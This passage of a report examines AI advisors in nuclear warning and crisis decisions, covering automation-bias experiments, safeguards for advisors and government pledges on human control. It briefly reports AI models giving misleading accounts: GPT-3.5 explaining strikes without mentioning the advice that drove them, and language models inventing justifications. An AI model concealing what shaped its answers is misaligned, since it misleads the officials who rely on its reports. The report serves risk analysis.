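The researcher also ran the experiment on two older language models, ten times per condition. Neither model struck without the reliable AI's advice, but with it GPT-3.5 struck in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. A government that uses one model to check another's assessment may therefore get agreement that adds no evidence. In five of GPT-3.5's nine strikes, its explanation described the indicators as alarming and did not mention the AI's advice. An official who read that explanation would have thought the model had reached its view from the evidence.

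### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public sample came from a 2022 survey and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Each participant identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right. They measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the suggestion.

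| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice, without advice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI suggestion, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following a wrong AI suggestion | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

On both measures of automation bias, the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets are better calibrated, meaning their trust more closely matches how reliable the system is.

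Skill at the task could explain part of the difference. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, about what guessing between two answers would produce, and someone guessing loses little by taking advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public, when AI tools were far more familiar, and 72 per cent of them were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove West Point's training caused the difference.

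The study interprets the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and concludes that it was equally common in both groups. The figure cannot support that interpretation. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so 44 per cent of all rounds is nearly every round in which it was right. The count almost certainly includes many rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer and the cadet had no reason to change it. The study is therefore decent evidence that the cadets resisted bad advice, but it does not show whether they also rejected good advice.

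### Do experienced officers defer more?

Evidence from serving personnel gives little support to the idea that soldiers simply obey machines. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reprints the summary of two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Some of this may have been reluctance to kill civilians, which soldiers could feel even if a human had recommended the strike.

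For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He asked them to imagine a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology. Each officer rated nine versions of it, which varied at random in features such as precision, purpose and human control. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when international rules governed it. Lushenko concludes that his results contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically.

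Lushenko's survey recorded what officers said about a technology after he had told them how precise it was, whereas the North Korean experiment recorded what people did with a specific piece of advice. In a nuclear crisis, nobody could tell the officers how precise the advisor was, because engineers have no real attacks to test it on.

Stated distrust may not be a safeguard either, because officers can approve systems they do not trust, as Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*. Kahn and colleagues add that if an organisation's procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the results can be bad even if no individual is biased. Superiors can also decide how far staff rely on a system. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that searches records for suspected combatants, said its operators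 had only seconds to check each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

Distrust also causes problems. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* mentions slow approval of targets as one. In a warning centre, the same delay would use up minutes that leaders need.

### What makes people more or less likely to catch an error?

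In the North Korean experiment, one earlier failure removed the effect. People who had seen the AI fail struck about as often as those who had no AI, and its estimate of 67 per cent did not significantly change their own. The researcher recommends showing such failures to operators in training. But the experiment did not test these people with a correct AI warning that was not obvious from the indicators. They may have learned to check the AI's output against the evidence, or to ignore the AI. If they ignored it, the training would protect operators from false alarms but make them more likely to miss real attacks, as earlier false alarms did to Israeli analysts before October 1973.

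People are less likely to catch a system's errors when it has a good record. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. A more accurate advisor can still do less harm overall. If an advisor is wrong once in 20 answers and its users miss 30 per cent of the errors, 1.5 per cent of its answers do harm. If it is wrong once in 1,000 and its users miss every error, 0.1 per cent do. But this calculation assumes that the advisor is as accurate in a nuclear crisis as it was on the ordinary days when its users came to trust it.

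The way an advisor is described can also affect whether people follow it. Kahn and colleagues told some participants that the AI or analyst had "undergone extensive testing and training", and told others that testing was still under way. The cadets switched nearly twice as often after the first description, but the choice of description made almost no difference to the public. It mattered little to the cadets whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but in this experiment the description had no connection to whether a suggestion was right. An advisor with an undeserved reputation for thorough testing might therefore mislead careful officers more than careless ones.

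Explanations have had mixed results. In the Israeli experiments, they made people less averse to the recommendations and more thoughtful in evaluating them. But a review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made users check the output for themselves.

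Users can catch an AI advisor's mistakes only if they can see the evidence. Everyone in the North Korean experiment could see all 25 indicators, yet almost a third of those with the reliable AI struck. A real system might use thousands of indicators, far too many for an official to read in a crisis.

Time pressure probably makes people worse at catching mistakes, because people under strain have less attention to spare for checking. Neither experiment isolates the effect of time pressure, because everyone in the North Korean experiment had the same time limit, and Kahn and colleagues hid parts of the aircraft in their harder rounds as well as increasing the time pressure.

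### Advice that can argue back

The officers who saw false missiles in 1980 had to telephone somebody to ask what the numbers on their display meant. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that companies now advertise for writing briefings, drafting reports and explaining events in prose. Palantir says that users of MetaConstellation, its software for combining data from satellites, radars and other sensors, can ask in plain English for more detail on a recommendation or for clarification of an output.

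Follow-up questions can expose an error. An official might ask which report supports a claim, or what the advisor would expect to see if the other side were only holding an exercise. Somebody can check the answer if it identifies a satellite image, but if the advisor only restates its claim in better prose, the official may feel more certain without having learned anything. GPT-3.5's explanations in the North Korean experiment would have had this effect.

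A conversation may also be more persuasive than a display because a language model can respond to each doubt, which a display can't. If an officer objected that five missiles were too few for a real attack, the model could respond that they might be meant to blind the radars before a larger attack. Russian officers had to consider that possibility in 1995, so the argument would be reasonable, but it would not be evidence that the five missiles existed.

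A trial with doctors gives some idea of how experts respond to written AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in AI. Doctors whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those who received no deliberate errors. Training and expertise clearly did not let the doctors catch every error. But no group worked without AI, so some of the gap may be due to good advice helping the other group. The trial also did not measure how much a model's arguments add to the effect of a recommendation alone.

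We can learn even less about argument from the experiments with aircraft and indicators, because neither let participants question the advisor. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. Reassuring results may not carry over either. A cadet who can reject a wrong label on an aircraft may still find it hard to reject a persuasive page about an adversary's intentions.

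### Slovic and Lin's argument

Correct information can also lead to a bad decision, as Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, and Herbert Lin, a specialist in security and technology, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 2026. They argue that AI could help cause a nuclear war by amplifying ordinary human failings, even if it doesn't launch a weapon, recommend a strike or intend harm.

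In psychic numbing, people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. People in a crisis can also focus narrowly on an immediate goal, such as saving troops, at the expense of remote consequences such as ruined harvests and mass starvation. Slovic and Lin argue that AI adds pressure by delivering warnings, images and interpretations faster than leaders can digest them. In their hypothetical example, an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving during an exercise, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation.

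The main evidence in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troop deaths. Support was 31.6 per cent among those offered a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and only four percentage points lower, at 27.6 per cent, among those offered one that would kill 2 million. The paper connects these results to psychic numbing and to the way people compare options.

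The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million fell to 5.1 per cent, but the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison, and support for one strike or the other rose to 40 per cent.

The survey is direct evidence of numbing among ordinary Americans, and good evidence that a list of options can change what people choose. The evidence for the second finding is a little weaker because participants had already answered once and might have changed some answers anyway when they reconsidered. If an AI advisor drafts options for a president, adding an extreme option could make a smaller nuclear strike more attractive, and an official who checked the advice for mistakes would find none if every casualty figure was correct.

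No AI took part in the survey, so it cannot show that AI amplifies these failings. Slovic and Lin's claims about speed and volume are plausible, but the survey's respondents faced neither a flood of information nor the pressure of a crisis. The false report about a Chinese ship that Slovic and Lin cite shows that a chatbot's error can reach military commanders, though officials caught it before anyone boarded the ship.

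### What do these studies say about a head of state?

None of these experiments tested a president or prime minister. Psychologists have some reason to expect leaders to share common biases. In Texas National Security Review's *Psychological Biases in the Era of Nuclear Weapons and AI* (2026), the political psychologist Rose McDermott says that "most people have them, most of the time". Horns of a Dilemma (2026), a podcast, lists four that she thinks can distort a leader's decisions in a crisis:

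- overconfidence
- the planning fallacy, or expecting plans to go better than they usually do
- the illusion of validity, or trusting a judgement because the evidence seems to fit together
- the prominence effect, or letting one important goal crowd out the others

The illusion of validity is the most worrying with a language model, which can arrange weak evidence into a coherent story within seconds.

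Experts disagree about whether leaders would defer to an AI. Peter W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that elected leaders are too confident in their own judgement to do so. But Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, expects leaders under stress to be vulnerable to automation bias. Neither has data on leaders. Singer's point is plausible, but confidence would not protect leaders who already expected an attack, because they could accept an AI assessment that agreed with them without feeling that they were deferring to a machine.

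A leader also has fewer chances than an operator to learn an advisor's faults. The participants in the North Korean experiment saw four outcomes before the test, and warning crews routinely handle false alarms. A president may face at most one nuclear warning in a career.

A president would probably hear the AI's conclusion from a general or an adviser, so several people could have a chance to catch an error. If each of three people independently had a 30 per cent chance of accepting a false assessment, all three would accept it less than 3 per cent of the time. But if the second and third assume that the first has checked it, the chance stays close to 30 per cent. For this reason, the studies of cadets and officers may be a better guide to a president's decision than any study of the president would be.

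Those officers would also decide how much of their doubt to pass on. Petrov reported a malfunction without mentioning his doubts. A general who half trusts an AI's assessment could also leave out his doubts and tell the president that an attack is under way.

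## What would make an AI advisor safer in a crisis?

An officer can pass on doubts about an AI's assessment only if procedures allow it. Designers and commanders can set up such procedures, and add other safeguards, before a crisis begins. Specialists disagree about how much governments should use AI for nuclear warning and advice.

### Keeping AI out

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, comes closest to wanting AI kept out. He argues that AI may distort the information leaders use, shorten the time they have to judge it, and give commanders menus of options that omit creative solutions. In the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the text of a talk to Nobel laureates, he warned that faster operations could weaken human oversight even of the plans behind key decisions. However, he objects only to "unconstrained" use.

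The best argument for a complete ban is that an advisor's builders have no real attacks to test it on, so they can't show that it lowers the risk of war, and a single error could start a nuclear war. Kimball also wants nuclear states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation, which would remove much of the demand for faster assessments.

But human analysts are just as untested against real nuclear attacks, and a ban would leave their errors in place. A ban would also come late, since Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI is "now integral" to its mission, chiefly for interpreting large streams of data. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to ordinary planning and intelligence. Both statements can be true, which makes a ban harder to define, because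 conventional intelligence also shapes what nuclear commanders believe.

### Narrow tasks with checks

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) favours using AI for planning, predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and keeping weapons safe and under control, but leaving critical decisions to people. It also recommends that governments set their own limits on AI, because they would struggle to verify an international agreement.

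Agahi would also let AI screen for false alarms. A program could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest a fault. Engineers can test both uses because rocket launches and sensor failures are frequent.

These tools would have helped with only some past alarms. In 1983, sunlight reflected off clouds looked enough like a rocket motor to pass the Soviet computer's checks, so a program would have needed examples of such reflections as well as of launches. In June 1980, a program monitoring the American sensors would have found nothing wrong, because the faulty chip was in the computer that wrote the messages.

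### Using AI to lower the risk of war

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case that AI could reduce nuclear risk, though it lists as many dangers as benefits. CNA, a research organisation, produced the study for the US State Department.

AI might give a leader more time to decide. McDonnell and colleagues estimate that crews need 5 to 15 minutes to carry out an order, out of the 30 minutes a land-based missile is in flight. If detection and assessment take 8 minutes and carrying out the order takes 15, the leader has 7 minutes to decide. If AI halved both delays, the leader would have more than 18.

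The minutes that AI saves help a leader only if the leader uses them to wait for better information. McDonnell and colleagues warn that if the United States, Russia and China all use AI to act faster than their rivals, each could have less time. An order that reaches the crews sooner also leaves less time for anyone to stop it.

AI could gain far more time in strategic warning. At the start of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, senior officials heard about the photographs of Soviet forces at least 36 hours after an American aircraft took them. A program that found the missiles in the photographs within minutes would have given President Kennedy another day to think.

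McDonnell and colleagues also suggest software that warns a government when a routine exercise or reconnaissance flight might cross an opponent's red line. NATO could have used such a warning before Able Archer, but the software would have needed information about what the KGB was looking for. Their boldest idea is an advisor trained to favour de-escalation. They argue that most of Kennedy's advisers recommended steps that would have led to nuclear war, and that a future president may have no adviser who argues for restraint. Such an advisor could widen a president's choices, but it should not also judge whether an attack is coming, because its training would push it towards missing one.

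Messmer agrees that AI in early warning could give leaders more time, but notes that a system trained on other kinds of crisis may misread a nuclear one. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, thinks AI could help officials "understand escalation pathways", though he would not let a computer decide to use nuclear weapons. The case for AI is strongest where engineers can test the tool or where it could save hours or days, and much weaker for a program that gives a president an assessment of an adversary's intentions within minutes.

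### When is decision support fit for use?

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives commanders three questions to ask about a decision support system: whether its purpose is clear, whether its training data supports its conclusions, and whether its users understand its output. The questions are meant for the battlefield, but they also suit a crisis advisor.

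They are deliberately wary of systems that predict events, unless the prediction rests on well-understood physics and directly applicable data. Calculating where a ballistic missile will land meets that standard, but predicting whether a government will attack does not. Some of the uncertainty also can't be removed. A million coin tosses can show that a coin is fair without showing how the next toss will land, and similarly, no amount of intelligence can reveal a decision that a leader hasn't made yet.

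A further problem with language models is that their purpose is vague. Probasco and colleagues describe demonstrations in which one program identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes actions and sends commands to drones. Because users can ask such a program anything, they will probably use it for tasks that nobody has tested.

The biggest weakness of an AI crisis advisor is its lack of relevant data. A model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston may fail in Germany, where the landscape looks different. A model trained on peacetime data may likewise fail in a crisis, when conditions differ from those it learned from. Researchers trying to predict uprisings have at most hundreds of cases. Probasco and colleagues consider AI less valuable than traditional intelligence analysis when observations are this scarce, and they doubt that simulated data can fill the gap for political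 questions.

Changing the wording of an AI advisor's output could help users understand it. A system could say that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90 per cent of past cases with the same signs, instead of announcing a 90 per cent chance of an uprising. For a nuclear attack, it might say, "These signs appeared in six earlier crises, and no attack followed." This wording is honest, and an official can check the six cases. But it could also reassure too much, since six peaceful outcomes are weak evidence that a seventh crisis will end the same way.

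By these tests, a program that tracks missiles can be fit for use, but one that judges intentions is not fit to be the basis for a warning. A program of the second kind could still suggest what analysts should look for next.

Probasco and colleagues also make five recommendations about people:

- set criteria for when staff may use a system and when they must stop
- train and formally qualify its operators
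- keep certifying that the whole unit can use it properly
- appoint an AI safety officer
- record every failure

If new models arrive within 30 days of release, as the Pentagon wants, a warning centre would have to recertify its staff about once a month or keep using an older model.

### Eight safeguards and their costs

The table covers eight safeguards for an advisor that a government has decided to use. The times are rough estimates.

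| Safeguard | Error it could catch | Error it would miss | Time in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source for every claim | A connection the program invented | A real source that is wrong | Seconds to minutes per claim |
| Confirmation from separate data and a separate model | A fault in one sensor, file or program | A deception that fools both | Minutes for missiles, days for intentions |
| Separate channels for test and live data | A simulated attack on a live screen | A false reading from a live sensor | None |
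| Several explanations with probabilities | Too much confidence in one explanation | An explanation nobody listed | A minute or more to read |
| Limits on use | An answer to a question outside the tested tasks | An error within those tasks | None, though leaders lose some help |
| Rehearsal with planted errors | Too much or too little trust among staff | An error the planners never imagined | None |
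| A route for dissent | An error that one person has noticed | An error that everybody believes | Under a minute to record, longer to settle |
| Contact with the adversary | A misread exercise, test or accident | A lie | Minutes at best |

To make claims traceable, the program attaches to each sentence the report, image or sensor reading that supports it, along with the date of that source. It marks any sentence without a source as its own inference. The claim that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components should have had that mark. An old date beside the entry for the school in Minab might have prompted somebody to check it. An officer still has to open the source, because a language model can cite a real document that doesn't support its claim. Asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute for checking the source. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that language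 models make up justifications to suit what users expect.

To confirm an assessment, a second team works from different sensors, with a different program or no program, and writes down its conclusion before seeing the first team's. Two products from different companies may run on the same underlying model, so commanders need to ask suppliers which model each one uses. If both teams start at the same time, the only delay is the wait for the slower one, but even that may be too long if a missile is fired from a nearby submarine.

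NORAD built a separate test centre to keep simulated attacks off its live screens. That separation would not be enough for an AI advisor that searches archives, because the archives contain war game scripts and exercise orders that read like real ones. Staff would have to label every such file when they create it, and the software would have to exclude labelled files from live searches. Labelling would not stop the advisor from mistaking an adversary's exercises for real operations.

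An advisor can also fill in a fixed form instead of giving one verdict. The form requires several explanations, at least one of them harmless, with a probability for each and the next observation that would tell them apart. During a missile alarm, that observation may be the most useful item, because a president who hears "probably false, and the radars will settle it in six minutes" knows what to wait for. The form should include a note that the probabilities may be little better than guesses.

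Limits on use work best when software enforces them. Kimball wants nuclear states to discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. For example, a command system could show people an AI's warning but block it from changing the readiness of any forces. In June 1980, by contrast, calling a conference automatically set off military preparations. Software limits can't, however, stop an analyst from asking another chatbot the same question.

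*Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022), a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study, recommends making more use of systems that depend on new technology in nuclear exercises. Organizers could mix false assessments with true ones without telling staff which are which. They should count the true warnings that staff reject as well as the false ones that staff accept.

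Unlike nuclear attacks, exercises can provide enough cases to measure an error rate. A crew that caught all 300 planted errors probably misses no more than about 1 per cent of errors of that kind. Staff would need to run these exercises on separate equipment, or the exercises might cause a false alarm.

A route for dissent lets an officer attach a short disagreement to an assessment, which no superior can remove before it reaches the president. The American crews of 1980 and the intelligence officer for warning in 1984 both lacked such a route. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) proposes a machine version, an algorithm trained on past false alarms that could generate arguments that an alert is false. But there have been few serious false alarms to train it on. If it objected to every alert, a leader would learn nothing from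 the fact that it had objected. It would be useful for producing specific objections that officers could check, such as that a radar should have detected the missiles by now but has not.

An adversary can sometimes clear up a misunderstanding that sensors can't. A denial alone is weak evidence, because an attacker would also deny attacking. An offer to halt an exercise or recall aircraft is better evidence, because the other side can watch it happen. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) discusses the work of the Institute for Security and Technology, whose CATALINK project aims to build a global communications system that would keep working in a conflict. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported a new American-Chinese channel in September, but a channel for discussing AI safety may not help an officer facing a missile alarm.

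Separate channels, limits and rehearsals suit missile alarms best because the time they require is spent before a crisis. Tracing every claim and comparing several explanations in detail suit strategic warning, where a day's delay is usually acceptable.

### What have governments promised?

Most official commitments concern the human role in using nuclear weapons. They differ in whether they also cover the information behind the decision.

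| Commitment | Made by | Covers information behind the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Yes |
| Paper for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States, Britain, France | Yes |
| Declaration at The Hague, February 2023 | Proposed by the United States | Yes |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | No |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | United States, China | Unclear |

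The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* reports that the State Department called at The Hague for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The version of the statement that other states endorsed that November omitted this call. The US State Department's *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction* (2025) restate the joint commitment with Britain and France to human control.

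American law does less. *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons* describes a bill from April 2023 that would have written into law the Pentagon's policy of keeping a human "in the loop". The defence authorisation act for 2025 contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The statement does not address how the president reaches that decision.

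In 2024 a State Department official asked China and Russia to match the Western pledge, according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. China agreed to the narrower statement with Biden that November, but Russia was not a party to it. Messmer wants every nuclear-armed state to make the same promise, separately if they can't agree on a joint text.

The newest understanding is broader and vaguer. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports what Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on television on 20 November, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen. He said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. "Involved" is weaker than "control". The quotation in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) has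 humans involved in decisions that the AI makes, which is weaker still, though a television remark is a poor guide to what the presidents meant. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

### A human decision based on a machine's judgement

Suppose an AI advisor combines satellite data, intercepted messages and diplomatic cables and concludes that an attack is probably under way. An officer who has no time to examine the evidence passes the conclusion to a general, who repeats it to the president, who orders a launch. No human has assessed whether the attack is real. Yet the Biden–Xi statement has been honoured, because a human made the decision, and a government could say it had met the Western commitments, because humans took part in informing the president.

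In September, retired general Jack Shanahan made this the central point of *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026). He said the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than from giving it authority over the weapons. He called the 2024 statement an important starting point.

A commitment that covered this case would have to specify what the humans must do. For instance, it could require that before any warning reaches the president, a named officer must have examined evidence that did not come from the AI and be able to say what it was. That would be slow, and in a short missile alarm the officer might have time only to confirm that a radar had detected something. But inspectors could check whether the requirement was being met. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026)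 likewise calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into "operational safeguards".

Fail-safe reviews could do some of that checking. These are independent, periodic examinations of whether a country's nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, urges every nuclear-armed country to hold new reviews that account for AI. It argues that AI may have undermined assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Reviewers could find a risk that crosses several agencies, such as a chatbot's report reaching a warning centre as ordinary intelligence. But they would miss later changes, which is a serious gap if the models change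 every month.

The prospects for a treaty are poor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February and that the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. Governments have not even formally renounced AI that launches weapons by itself. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) adds that states have no shared definition of "human control".

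Perry World House is nevertheless hopeful about agreements on AI. It argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so a rule agreed now could stay relevant for years, and that many testing standards for AI are already public because the technology has commercial origins. The Pentagon's 30-day target is a reason to doubt that armed forces will absorb AI slowly, though fielding a model quickly doesn't mean that a warning centre will soon depend on it.

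Governments also need a treaty less for checking AI advisors than for limiting missiles. A country that gives up missiles unilaterally may become weaker, but one that checks its AI advisor lowers its risk of starting a war by mistake, whatever its rivals do. The main drawback is that checks slow decisions, and a government that fears a surprise attack may not accept the delay.
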